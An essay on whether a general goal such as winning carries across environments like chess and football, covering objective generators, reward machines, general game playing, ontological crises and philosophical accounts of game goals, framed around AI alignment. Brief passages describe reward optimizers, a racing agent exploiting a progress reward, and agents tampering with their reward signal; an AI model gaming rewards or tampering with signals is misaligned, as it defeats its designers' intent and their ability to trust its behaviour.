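# Whether One Goal Can Be Pursued Across Very Different Environments

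## Winning at chess and winning at football

A general goal is one that can be stated without mentioning any particular setting, such as winning, staying out of debt or pleasing one's parents. People constantly use goals like these to explain each other's behavior in settings that have almost nothing in common. If a woman studies chess openings until midnight and runs sprints on a football pitch at seven the next morning, her friends might say that she likes to win. Whether she has one goal in both places or two similar ones is a question for philosophy and psychology. It also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Designers train a system in some settings and use it in others, so they need to know whether a goal they see in training will persist, in any useful sense, when the setting changes.

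Chess and football suit the question because success in one does not exist in the other. A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the opposing king from which it cannot escape, or when the opponent resigns or runs out of time. A football team wins by having more goals than the other side when the match ends. Each game has its own success condition, a test of which outcomes in that game count as winning. A local objective is what a player steers towards during play, and it can be much narrower than the success condition. Examples are trapping the king in chess and holding a one-goal lead in football with five minutes left, which may mean hardly attacking.

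### Where the example comes from

The pairing of chess and football comes from an online discussion that began in August 2022 with the question of what a powerful AI agent would end up wanting if a person trained it by pressing a reward button whenever it made them smile. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that training favours compact solutions and so probably yields a search procedure with a few simple objectives. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an essay from the same month, quotes his comment and disputes it.

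One commenter thought the same economy could apply to objectives. An agent could have an objective generator, which takes in the current environment and the agent's beliefs and produces objectives to match. The agent would then steer towards different things in different environments, rather than carrying one fixed objective between them.

Another commenter saw this as only a difference of wording, and argued that winning can reasonably be called a goal even though it leads to different short-term objectives in chess and in football. The advocate of generators firmly disagreed and called this a type error.

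The phrase comes from programming, where every item has a type and a function that returns a number is not itself a number. Write $E$ for an environment, $b$ for the agent's beliefs and $o$ for an objective. A generator $g$ is then a function with

$$g(E, b) = o.$$

For chess, $g$ returns checkmate. For football, it returns "keep the lead" if the agent believes its team is ahead by one goal near the end, and "score" if the agent believes its team is behind by one. The agent steers towards the objective $o$, which is a condition of the world, and not towards $g$. The commenter compared $g$ to a search procedure, which is distinct from the plans it finds, and to a GPT language model, which is distinct from the many sentences it can produce.

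The defender of "winning" then asked whether an observer could run the generator on many environments, collect the pairs of environment and objective, and say something general about what the agent is trying to do in all of them. The opponent agreed that an observer may well find a common thread and label it "winning", but said the label should not then be applied to the mechanism that produces it. The defender replied that the dispute was verbal, because the defender used "goal" for what the opponent called an "objective generator", and "local implementation of a goal" for what the opponent called an "objective".

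The defender still preferred the older word, because the steps from general to particular seemed to form a continuum: wanting to be a winner, to win at chess, to win this game, to make progress this turn, to make this move. It is hard to find the point on that list where goals stop and plans begin. (The two also turned out to differ about mechanism, over whether an agent really contains a generator or has a plain goal that its planning translates.)

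The two accepted the same description of the example, but their remaining disagreement may be about more than words, because calling something a goal creates expectations about the agent. Someone who hears that an agent's goal is winning will expect it to try to win at a third game, to change its play if the rules change, and perhaps to lose interest in both games if it stops caring about winning. These expectations depend on different facts about the agent, so one can be correct even if another is wrong.

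### The basic terms

An environment is the setting an agent acts in, with its own states, possible actions and rules. In chess, a state is the position on the board plus a few facts about the game so far, such as whose turn it is. The actions are the legal moves, and each move leads to exactly one new position. In football, a state includes where the ball and the twenty-two players are, how fast they are moving, the score and the time on the clock. The actions are kicks, runs and tackles, and the same kick can have different results. Formally, an environment consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

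Whoever describes an environment chooses how much to include in it. In chess, the environment can be the board alone or can also include the tournament hall and a nervous opponent.

A policy is the rule, learned or designed, by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. A chess policy takes in a position and returns a move, so it cannot play football. Someone who plays both games has either two policies or one policy whose inputs cover both. The difference is partly a matter of description, since anyone can combine two policies into one with the rule "if there is a board, use the chess policy; if there is a ball, use the football policy". Having one policy is therefore not the same as having one goal.

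A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm makes actions that led to higher reward more likely in future. The simplest reward function for chess or football gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Designers often add other rewards, because the algorithm can learn little about which actions helped from a single number at the end of a long game. When the developers of an agent for the video game *Dota* rewarded only wins and penalised only losses, training ran about ten times slower than with their fuller set of rewards, and it partly stalled midway. For the same reason, a designer of a football agent might reward possession of the ball, although possession is different from winning and pursuing it sometimes makes winning harder.

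An agent's reward function does not necessarily reveal its goal. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about model-free policy gradients (reinforcement-learning methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns), defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In the essay's example, such an agent would take the reward and leave a pizza uneaten. In chess, it would prefer a false win credited by a faulty scoring program to a real win that the program fails to record. Many agents could earn high rewards in training without having that preference.

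A utility function assigns each outcome a number based on how much the agent is taken to want it. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent prefers the option with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Chess tournaments usually give 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, while football leagues usually give 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a player's utilities follow the points, and she can either take a certain draw or gamble, winning with probability $p$ and losing otherwise. In chess the gamble is worth $p$ and the draw ½, so she should gamble when $p$ is above one half. In football the gamble is worth $3p$ and the draw 1, so she should gamble when $p$ is above one third. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, she should take the draw in chess and gamble in football. She ranks the three results in the same order in both games, and her friends would say she is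 trying to win at both, but the goal of winning does not determine how much risk she will take.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In chess, capturing the queen is normally instrumental to checkmate. Checkmate may in turn be instrumental to winning, and winning to a prize. Under the ordinary rules, nobody could tell by their moves whether a player wants checkmate for its own sake or only in order to win. Changing the rules so that the checkmated player wins would reveal the difference. A player who wanted checkmate only in order to win would now move her own king into danger, while one who wanted it for its own sake would keep trying to trap the opposing king, and would lose.

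### What "the same goal" can mean

We can use these terms to distinguish three meanings of "she has the same goal at chess and at football".

On the predictive reading, the hypothesis that she is trying to win predicts what she does in both chess and football. Anyone who supposes this, and who knows roughly what she believes and how well she plays, can foresee that she will study openings, sprint, and waste time in the last five minutes. This reading leaves open what goes on inside her. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly defines a reward optimizer by its choices, so an agent can fit the definition without explicitly representing reward.

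*Chess bots do not have goals* emphasises that a predictive claim applies only to the environments it covers. The essay accepts that a chess program choosing among legal moves optimises winning or some proxy for it. But the program does not protest when an opponent makes an illegal move, bait weak players into mistakes, or look for more games to win, so "trying to win" may not describe its behaviour beyond the board. This missing behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that can only make legal moves could not look for new games even if winning more games were its goal. The essay's better point is that many utility functions look like "trying to win" on the board but can differ anywhere else.

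The claim that her two goals have the same content is a claim about what she wants. She may want to beat an opponent in both games, and would describe her goal that way herself. Or she may want the king trapped at chess and the ball in the net at football, each for its own sake, and only her friends call both "winning". The announcement about checkmate would distinguish these two cases, as would a football competition in which the side with fewer goals went through.

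The causal reading concerns the state, in her brain or in a machine's network, that causes the behaviour. If one state causes both the midnight study and the morning sprints, changing it should affect both. Suppose somebody persuades her that caring about winning is childish. If she sleeps in the next morning and leaves the chess books shut, that is some evidence for a single state, but not proof, because one argument can change two states at once.

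Even within one game, similar moves can have different causes. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, considers tens of thousands of positions before it chooses a move. It also contains a network that can pick a move without that search, which its designers trained to imitate the search's results. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the essay's author expected, without being sure, that the network alone does no searching. If so, the full program and the network choose moves in different ways, though an observer who sees only the moves might say that both play to win.

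The three readings often agree, which is why one phrase is enough in ordinary speech. But even small changes to the example of the woman with the chess books can make them disagree.

Suppose a woman plays chess for prize money, which she needs for rent, and football because she loves to see her teammates celebrate. "She is trying to win" predicts her play in both games, but she wants different things from them, and different mental states motivate her. If a sponsor offered more for second place than for first at chess, she would lose the final on purpose, but she would still play just as hard at football.

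Suppose that, instead of her, a robot plays both games using two separate programs, each with its own copy of the instruction "choose whatever makes winning likelier". The copies have the same content, and one hypothesis still predicts both performances, but each performance has a separate cause. If an engineer deletes the instruction from the chess program, the robot still plays football the same way.

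The objective generator from the 2022 discussion reverses this. It takes in the game and outputs "checkmate" or "keep the lead", and the agent then wants that result for its own sake. Damaging the generator would impair play in both games, so they share a cause, but there is no one thing that the agent wants in both. If the agent were told that winning was the common theme of its objectives, it might have no reason to prefer winning in general to the checkmate in front of it.

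Prediction can also fail while the other two hold. A beginner may want to win at both games, out of the same ambition, but believe that stalemate is a win. (It is a draw, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check.) An observer who knows only that she wants to win will expect her to avoid stalemate when she is far ahead, but she will try to reach it. The observer can correct the prediction by including her mistaken belief. However, almost any move will fit the goal of winning if the observer may invent a belief to explain it.

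The two commenters were therefore answering slightly different questions. The one who defended "winning" as a goal began from what the agent's actions have in common. The objector was willing to accept that they have something in common, and even that a single mechanism produces them, and denied only that the mechanism is something the agent wants.

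## How a general goal becomes a local objective

The commenter who called "winning" a goal thought that an agent with this goal stores it in a plain form and uses its ordinary planning to work out what it amounts to in the current environment. The advocate of objective generators thought an agent could do without the stored goal, because a learned process could produce an objective directly from the environment. Either kind of agent would try to checkmate its opponent in chess and outscore the other team in football. They differ in what they store, and so in what someone would have to change to make them pursue something else.

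### Stored goals and generators

Suppose a chess player has the goal "win" stored in her memory, along with the rules of chess. She combines the two, concludes that she has to checkmate the opposing king, and plans from there. On the football pitch, she combines the same goal with the rules of football. The defender of this picture did not specify what form the stored goal takes. It might be an exact utility function that mentions no environment, or a goal defined for some default environment, which the agent then adapts to others. The defender suspected that people's goals are of the second kind.

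An agent's goals can range from general to specific, from "I want to be a winner" through "I want to win this game" to "I want to make this move." Near the general end, the agent works out what winning means in chess, and near the specific end, it works out how to do well this turn. The defender took this to be one planning process, in which the most specific objectives are simply plans. If that is right, an agent needs no separate mechanism for producing objectives.

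The argument for generators is that a process that computes an objective from the environment can be smaller than a list of objectives, just as a search procedure is smaller than a list of plans for every situation. The objectives it computes would probably resemble whatever earned reward in training. This doesn't show that a generator is smaller than a fixed general goal combined with something to interpret it. The word "win" takes up less room than any generator, but it is useless without an interpreter, which takes up room too. If an agent already needs a general planner, the interpreter may add almost nothing to its size.

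The types make the comparison more exact. Write $S_E$ for the states of an environment $E$. A local objective is a function

$$u_E : S_E \to \mathbb{R}$$

that scores the states of that one environment. The chess objective can score a position on the board and can do nothing with a football match. Leaving beliefs aside for the moment, a generator $g$ takes in an environment and returns such a function, so $g(E) = u_E$. An interpreter $I$ takes in two things, a stored goal $G$ and an environment, and also returns a local objective: $I(G, E) = u_E$.

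If $G$ is fixed at "win", the interpreter has one input left, and $I(\text{win}, \cdot)$ has the same type as the objective generator $g$. In terms of types, every agent that interprets a stored goal therefore contains an objective generator. But an agent can have a generator without a separate part that plays the role of $G$. Replacing "win" with "give the crowd a good show" in the interpreting agent would change how it plays chess, football and games it has never encountered. An agent without a stored goal may have no single place where an engineer could make that change.

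### One function in place of many

A generator works in two steps. It takes $E$ and returns a function, and that function takes a state $s$ and returns a number, $g(E)(s)$. Anyone can merge the two steps by defining

$$U(E, s) = g(E)(s).$$

$U$ is a single function that takes an environment $E$ and one of its states $s$. One can recover the generator $g$ from $U$ by holding $E$ fixed and letting $s$ vary, which programmers call currying. If $g$ returns "checkmate" for chess and "more goals than the other side" for football, then $U(\text{chess}, s)$ is 1 when the opposing king is in checkmate, and $U(\text{football}, s)$ is 1 when the team has more goals at the final whistle.

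If one agent pursues $g(E)$ in each environment $E$ and another always pursues $U$, and they have the same beliefs and skill, they will behave identically in every environment because they rank the same options by the same numbers. An observer could not tell from their behavior which agent is which.

The generator in the 2022 discussion also took the agent's beliefs $b$ as an input. The same step gives $U(E, b, s)$, but this is an odd utility function because the value of an outcome depends on what the agent believes. Decision theorists normally keep beliefs out of the utility function and use them only as probabilities to weight the outcomes. On that approach, a footballer who learns that her team is behind will play differently without wanting to win any more or less.

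This rewriting works for every generator, even one whose outputs are unrelated. If $g$ returned "checkmate" for chess and "get my socks wet" for football, $U$ would still exist. So the fact that a single $U$ exists is no evidence that the agent has a single goal in any interesting sense.

$U$ also contains information that we can't infer from how the agent plays. If we multiply all the football scores by 100 and leave the chess scores alone, the agent will play both games just as before, because it compares outcomes only within each game. The factor matters only when the agent has to choose between the games, for instance when a chess final and a football final fall on the same afternoon.

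The practical difference between the two structures appears in new environments. In antichess, players must capture whenever they can, and whoever gets rid of all their pieces wins. An interpreter, which stores the goal of winning and can read the rules, would start giving its pieces away. A generator that was trained on ordinary chess and responds to the look of the board would probably return "checkmate" again. But a generator that also responds to the written rules would do as well as the interpreter, so success at antichess would not prove that an agent stores a separate item called "win". What the agent does in the new game depends on whether its objectives come from the rules or from features that were only correlated with reward in training.

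### From winning to holding a lead

Let $v$ give each result a value, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Let $w_E$ be the success condition of game $E$, extended to draws and losses, so that it assigns one of the three results to every finished game. In football $w_E$ compares the goals at the final whistle, and in chess it checks for checkmate, stalemate and so on. The local objective is then

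$$u_E(s) = v(w_E(s)).$$

The same $v$ serves for both games, and everything peculiar to chess or football is in $w_E$.

This objective scores only finished games, while a player needs something to steer towards now. Suppose a football match has ten minutes left and, to keep the sums short, there will be at most one more goal. If the team defends, it scores with probability 0.05 and concedes with probability 0.10. If it attacks, it scores with probability 0.25 and concedes with probability 0.20. When the team is one goal ahead, conceding turns a win into a draw, so defending is worth $0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times ½ = 0.95$ and attacking is worth $0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times ½ = 0.90$. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

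| Score now | Value of defending | Value of attacking | Local objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal ahead | 0.95 | 0.90 | keep the lead |
| Level | 0.475 | 0.525 | score |
| One goal behind | 0.025 | 0.125 | score |

New information can change the objective while the score stays the same. Suppose the referee sends off two opponents, and the team now estimates its probability of conceding at 0.06 if it sits back and 0.04 if it keeps the ball at the other end. Defending the lead is worth 0.97 and attacking 0.98. A team that chooses by the value of winning will attack, but a generator that uses only the score and the clock will still return "keep the lead".

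Suppose the woman is in a chess endgame with only her king left, against a king and a pawn. Her king blocks the pawn, and correct play would draw. She can't checkmate with a bare king, so unless her opponent resigns, the best result she can get is a draw, worth ½. If staying in front of the pawn draws 95 times in 100, it is worth 0.475, and if moving away draws 20 times in 100, it is worth 0.10. Her objective is now to hold the blockade, and she would welcome a stalemate. If she were a queen ahead, she would avoid stalemate, because it would give her ½ instead of the 1 she could get by winning.

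Her opponent values the results the same way but aims to keep the game going in case she makes a mistake. The opponent has the pawn and cannot lose, so playing on carries no risk. If the chance of a losing mistake is 5 in 100, playing on is worth $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times ½ = 0.525$, slightly more than the 0.5 for a draw.

These examples also suggest a break in the defender's continuum. The rules of chess make checkmate the objective for a player who wants to win, but defending a lead becomes the objective because someone estimates that it improves the odds of winning.

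### When the rules supply the success condition

The discussion so far has assumed that $w_E$ is given. An agent with a stored goal of winning still has to learn the success condition of each game, and the easiest way is to be told. General game playing, a branch of AI research with its own competition since 2005, works this way. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes how the programs receive the rules when play begins, in a logical notation called the Game Description Language (GDL). They don't rely on built-in knowledge of a particular game.

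A GDL description is a short logic program with a few reserved words. The word `init` marks the facts that hold at the start, `legal` marks the moves a player may make, and `next` marks what will be true after a move. The word `terminal` marks the positions where the game ends, and `goal` gives each player's score there, from 0 to 100. In noughts and crosses, the success condition for the player of crosses takes three lines:

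```
goal(crosses, 100) <= line(x)
goal(crosses, 50)  <= ~line(x) & ~line(o) & ~open
goal(crosses, 0)   <= line(o)
```

The second line covers a full board where nobody has three in a row (`~` means "not", and `open` means a blank cell remains). Other rules define `line` and `open` from the marks in the cells. Dividing the scores by 100 gives the 1, ½ and 0 of the previous examples.

A program can use such a description to derive everything it needs to play. It starts from the facts under `init`, works out its legal moves, and uses the `next` rules to compute the position that each combination of moves would produce. It repeats this until it reaches positions that satisfy `terminal`, then looks up the `goal` values. It can search every line of play in a small game, but in chess it has to stop early and estimate how promising the unfinished positions are.

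Only the reserved words have a fixed meaning from one game to the next. According to *IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009), a word like `cell` means nothing to the program beyond what the rules imply, and people who write game descriptions often scramble the vocabulary to make this plain. The tutorial's example uses `fiets`, Dutch for bicycle, as the name of the fact that records whose turn it is. A program that had learned to look for three marks in a row whenever it met the word `cell` would get no help from that habit in a scrambled game, while one that looks up `goal` would play as well as before. General game players are therefore a clear case of a stored goal with an interpreter. The stored goal is "finish with a high `goal` value", and anyone can inspect the logical reasoning that applies it to a new game.

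This stored goal differs from winning in the usual sense because GDL games need not be competitive. Two players can both finish with 100, so other players' scores don't count toward the goal of a program that aims for 100. A designer could also write a game in which some player can never reach 100. The field excludes such games with a condition called weak winnability. *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) states it formally, requiring that for each player, some sequence of moves ends the game with a `goal` value of 100 for that player. The sequence may require the opponents to cooperate, so the condition doesn't guarantee that a good player can force a win.

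GDL is also limited to finite, discrete, deterministic games in which the players have complete information, as *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (2020) explains. Football does not fit this description, so a GDL program that can learn chess from a page of rules cannot be given the rules of football.

Writing down a success condition can take some judgement even in a board game. The developers of AlphaGo gave their program +1 for winning at Go and −1 for losing. But as Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem*, rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases about who has won, so the developers had to adopt one that always yields a computable score. Designing a reward for racing was harder. Sony's researchers first rewarded a driving program for its progress around the track in the video game *Gran Turismo*. The program learned to follow a fast rival at a safe distance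 and still collect this reward, so the researchers added one for overtaking. People supplied the success condition in both cases. Mathewson expects people to keep supplying rewards, but doubts that hand-coding a reward function for each new environment can work outside the laboratory, because nobody programs the environment there.

Sometimes an agent can watch a game but has no access to the rules. *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* concerns this task, in which a learner has to use records of play to work out rules that predict the legal moves, the next position, the end of the game and the `goal` values. Similarly, someone who wants to win at an unfamiliar game in a foreign park has the general goal before she knows what winning requires.

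### One task in many environments

GDL repeats the whole success condition for each game. Reward machines, a formalism from reinforcement learning, separate the part of a task that stays the same from the part that changes with the environment. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine over a list of propositions such as "the agent has reached the coffee". The machine has a few internal states, and it changes state and gives reward according to which propositions are true.

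In the paper's running example, an agent in an office laid out as a grid must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in state $m_0$ and moves to $m_1$ when the agent reaches the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the agent steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops without giving a reward.

The machine contains no coordinates. A labelling function $L$ connects it to the building by determining which propositions are true after each step. When the agent takes action $a$ and goes from state $s$ to $s'$, the machine moves from its state $m$ to

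$$m' = \delta(m, L(s, a, s')),$$

where $\delta$ is the machine's table of transitions. In another building the coffee and the office are in other places, so $L$ has to change, but the machine can stay as it is.

Winning can be described in the same way. Its machine needs only one working state and the propositions "won", "drawn" and "lost", for which it gives 1, ½ and 0. The labelling functions that determine which of these is true in chess and in football are the functions $w_E$ introduced earlier. Because the machine is so small, these functions contain nearly all of the definition of winning.

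Toro Icarte and colleagues also show that a machine and an environment are together equivalent to a single ordinary reward function over pairs $\langle s, m \rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. Any policy earns the same expected reward under either description. This repeats the rewriting of $g$ as $U$, but adds $m$ to record what has already happened. The record is needed because the reward for reaching the office depends on whether the agent fetched the coffee first, which can't be determined from its current location.

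One description can be more useful to a learner than the other even when both give the same rewards. The researchers tested learning methods on ten tasks in a grid world modelled on the video game *Minecraft*, using ten randomly generated maps. One task was to get iron and wood in either order and then use a factory to make a bridge. Methods that could use the machine's structure learned far faster than a standard method that had only the combined states. The researchers called the standard method "hopeless" there without further help.

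A poor choice of labels can make a task impossible to state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) specifies that the labels must keep enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the task is over. If the football labels recorded every goal but not which side scored it, no machine could determine who had won. Reward machines also cannot count without limit, because they have finitely many states. A machine for football could track a goal difference between −20 and 20 with 41 states, but it is simpler to let the labelling function read the scoreboard.

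Until recently, people had to write the labelling function by hand for each environment. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to judge from images of the environment which propositions are true. A language model can also write the machine itself from a description of the task. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine it wrote was equivalent to an expert's, and in the other six it was malformed.

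The labels caused more difficulty than the machines. In one simulated task, a robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. Using an expert's machine, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time when trained with true labels and 53 per cent of the time when trained with the vision model's labels. The vision model was least reliable at judging whether the drawer and window were closed. On the other eleven tasks, the robot did about as well with the model's labels as with the true ones. In the drawer and window task, the robot had the correct abstract task but learned it badly because it often had wrong information about whether it was succeeding.

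*ARM-FM* (2025) presents a similar system that turns a description in ordinary language and a picture of the environment into a reward machine. Such systems have the type of an objective generator, since they take in an environment and produce an objective. The description serves as a stored goal because it can stay the same across environments. Holding it fixed while varying the picture gives $I(G, \cdot)$.

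The abstract task may also be impossible in a given environment. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) paired reward machines with randomly generated grids of rooms, and most of the pairs were impossible. For example, a task might be to open a red door in a grid with no doors. Choosing only tasks about objects that are present helps, but a key can be present and still be out of reach. Agents trained on random pairs learned to solve almost nothing, while agents trained mainly on pairs at the edge of their ability did much better. Similarly, the general goal of winning gives a woman nothing to aim at when she goes for a walk alone, unless she invents a race.

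### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent can also lose a success condition it already had by changing its mind about what the world contains. In a comment on adamShimi's essay *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), Wentworth remarked that people's goals concern things like cars and trees, not individual atoms. If a better theory of the world doesn't include the things in an agent's goal, it is unclear what would satisfy that goal.

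De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the agent's model of its environment. In one of his examples, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, that definition no longer applies.

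De Blanc proposes translating the agent's old goal into its new model. An agent could instead avoid the problem by having goals only about its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this option because programmers usually care about the world itself, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with the signal.

The agent's utility function $U_0$ scores the states of the old model, $O_0$, but is undefined on those of the new one, $O_1$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones, so that the agent can give each new state the utility of its old counterpart. The new utility function is then $U_0 \circ \phi$. If the map is uncertain and a new state corresponds to several old ones with different probabilities, its utility is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities.

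To find the map $\phi$, he considers only models with finitely many states. Each action $x$ has a table $T^x$ of probabilities for moving from one state to another, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. A good map should depend on how the models work, not on the names of their states. If the two models have nearly the same structure, the map should come close to matching their states one to one.

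De Blanc turns these requirements into a test of prediction. Let $\psi$ be a second map, from old states to new ones. Starting from a new state, the agent translates it into the old model with $\phi$, predicts there what action $x$ will do, and translates the result back with $\psi$. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold when the agent starts from the old model. Observations should agree too. Writing $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly $Q$ approximates $P$ that is zero when they are equal, one chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimise

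$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

His worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, it can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end, so $U_0$ is 0, 0, 0, 1 from left to right. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, found several different solutions, and kept the one that met the criterion best. It gave this $\phi$, where each column shows which old squares correspond to a new one:

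| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end square maps to the corresponding old end square, and the new middle square is split almost evenly between the two old middle squares. Under $U_0 \circ \phi$ the five squares are worth 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the right end is still the best place for the agent to stand, as most people would expect.

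The split does no harm here because both of the old middle squares were worth 0. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second square from the left, its new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. Even if it knew it was in the middle square, it would value being there about as much as an even chance of being in the second square. The original goal does not require this compromise. The middle square could equally count as a full success or as a failure, and the prediction test cannot decide between these options because it concerns how the squares behave, not why anyone wanted to stand in one of them. If the agent had been happy with either of the old middle squares, all three new middle squares would be worth about 1 and the problem would disappear.

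The original goal can be ambiguous even when the map between environments is clean. In the four-square corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square, so both goals give the utilities 0, 0, 0, 1, but in the five-square corridor they are different squares. De Blanc mentions the square next to the right end as a barely plausible alternative, but it would be the correct answer for someone who wanted to be three steps from a door on the left. The old utility function doesn't show which goal its author had in mind. The method selects the right end because that square looks and behaves like the old right end.

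De Blanc intended programmers to use such a method before switching an agent on. They would write a utility function for one model that they understood, and the method would translate it for every other model the agent might come to adopt. With a map $\phi_E$ for each model $E$, this gives

$$g(E) = U_0 \circ \phi_E,$$

which is an objective generator built around a stored goal. It is also a precise version of the suggestion that people's goals belong to a default environment and need adapting to others.

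He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also has several solutions, and an agent that settled on a worse map could end up with a different goal. A more basic problem for chess and football is that the method assumes the agent has the same actions and possible observations in both models, and that the models are similar because they describe the same reality. It might help a footballer whose understanding of football improves. But a chess player who takes up football has new actions and observations, and she couldn't work out from a map between pitches and chessboards that she should put the ball in the net. She has to learn that from the rules or from someone who already knows the game.

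## Whether winning is itself something to aim at

A footballer who knows the rules knows roughly what to do with the ball, but being told only to win doesn't help her work that out. The philosopher J. David Velleman argued that winning, taken by itself, is not an aim at all.

### Formal and substantive objects

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, calls winning the formal object of a competitive game. An activity's formal object is a goal that people can state only by using the idea of that activity's goal. "Winning," for example, just means succeeding in a competition. Similarly, the formal object of a hunt is the quarry, and that of a question is the answer. A substantive object is a goal that people can state without that idea, such as a trapped king, a particular fox or the year a war ended.

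Velleman argues that an activity with a formal object must also have a substantive one. Suppose a man says he has invented a game and tells his friends that they have to win. They ask what counts as winning, and he has no answer. Nothing they do could be a win or a loss, so he hasn't finished inventing the game. Velleman adds that telling them to make a competent showing would not help, because competence at a game is a disposition to succeed at it, and the man still hasn't said what success is.

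In chess, the formal object is winning, and the substantive object, checkmate, specifies what winning consists in. A player who has delivered checkmate has already won, so checkmate is not a means to winning in quite the way that capturing the queen is a means to checkmate. A player can still want checkmate only because it counts as winning. Nobody can deduce the substantive object from the formal one, because knowing what "win" means is not enough to work out that a chess player wins by checkmate.

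Velleman's paper is about whether some reasons for acting apply to people regardless of what they want, and it uses games only as an illustration. A philosopher who believes in such reasons has to say what they are, but might try to avoid this by saying only that rational people are inclined to do whatever is rational. Velleman replies that this supplies only a formal object, not a substantive one.

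He finds a similar problem in the ancient doctrine that every action aims at the good. If "good" means whatever an action aims at, the doctrine is true even of Milton's Satan, who makes evil his good, but it doesn't identify any particular thing that all actions aim at. If "good" has a meaning of its own, the doctrine makes a definite claim, but it implies that no one knowingly pursues what they think is bad.

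Velleman himself suggests that actions do share a substantive aim, which is to be in conscious control of what one is doing. If a child knocks a glass off the table, your hand may shoot out and catch it before you know what is happening. That movement has a goal, but you did not direct it. If an older child calls "catch!" and throws the glass, you can make the same movement on purpose. On Velleman's account, the second catch also has the aim of controlling your own behaviour. He stresses that this aim is not an end you have in view, or one that your other ends all serve. If he is right, all of a person's actions can share an aim even though it is not what she is after in any of them.

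### When the game supplies the object

A woman who plays several games could answer Velleman that she wants to achieve whatever counts as winning in the game she is playing. In the notation used earlier, she wants an outcome $s$ for which $w_E(s)$ is a win. This picks out a definite outcome, such as checkmate in chess or a higher score in football, only once $E$ is specified.

Velleman's argument is compatible with this answer. He grants that someone can try to find the best way to reply as long as there is a substantive question to reply to. His point is about what an activity needs in order to have an object, and chess and football already meet that requirement. A person's general wish to win can take its content from these games.

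If a programmer deletes only the `goal` lines from a game description, the general game players described earlier can still work out every legal move, but they have no basis for preferring one to another. Restoring the lines gives these programs something to aim at again, without any change to the programs themselves.

The woman's general wish to win would make a difference if the rules changed, as in the earlier example where the checkmated player wins. One might otherwise suspect that the wish has no effect, because she now simply wants checkmate in one game and goals in the other.

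The answer fails where nobody has defined what counts as success. A man who resolves to win at life has no rules to consult, so he has to decide for himself what winning means, and the resolution doesn't help him decide. Two people could make the same resolution, and one might pursue wealth while the other pursues holiness.

Some sports fall between these cases. In *On Judged Sports*, Hurka (2019) argues that divers and figure skaters aim to dive or skate beautifully, and that the required somersaults and jumps make this harder. Beauty is a substantive object, because people can recognise it without knowing who won. But a diver who wants to win has to form some idea of what is beautiful, because the rules don't define beauty the way the rules of chess define checkmate.

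### Winning within the rules

Velleman says little about how a player must reach the object of a game. The means matter in football, because a player who carries the ball over the line in her hands has put it in the goal without scoring. The philosopher Bernard Suits built an analysis of games around this difference in *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) and again in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978).

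Suits imagines a long-distance runner who, when asked his purpose, could say that he wants to cross the finish line ahead of the others, to win the race, or to take part in it. Suits points out that these are different goals, since a runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first without winning. He calls being first across the line the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game, because people can describe it before any game exists. In golf, the prelusory goal is to have the ball in the hole, which anyone can achieve by dropping it in.

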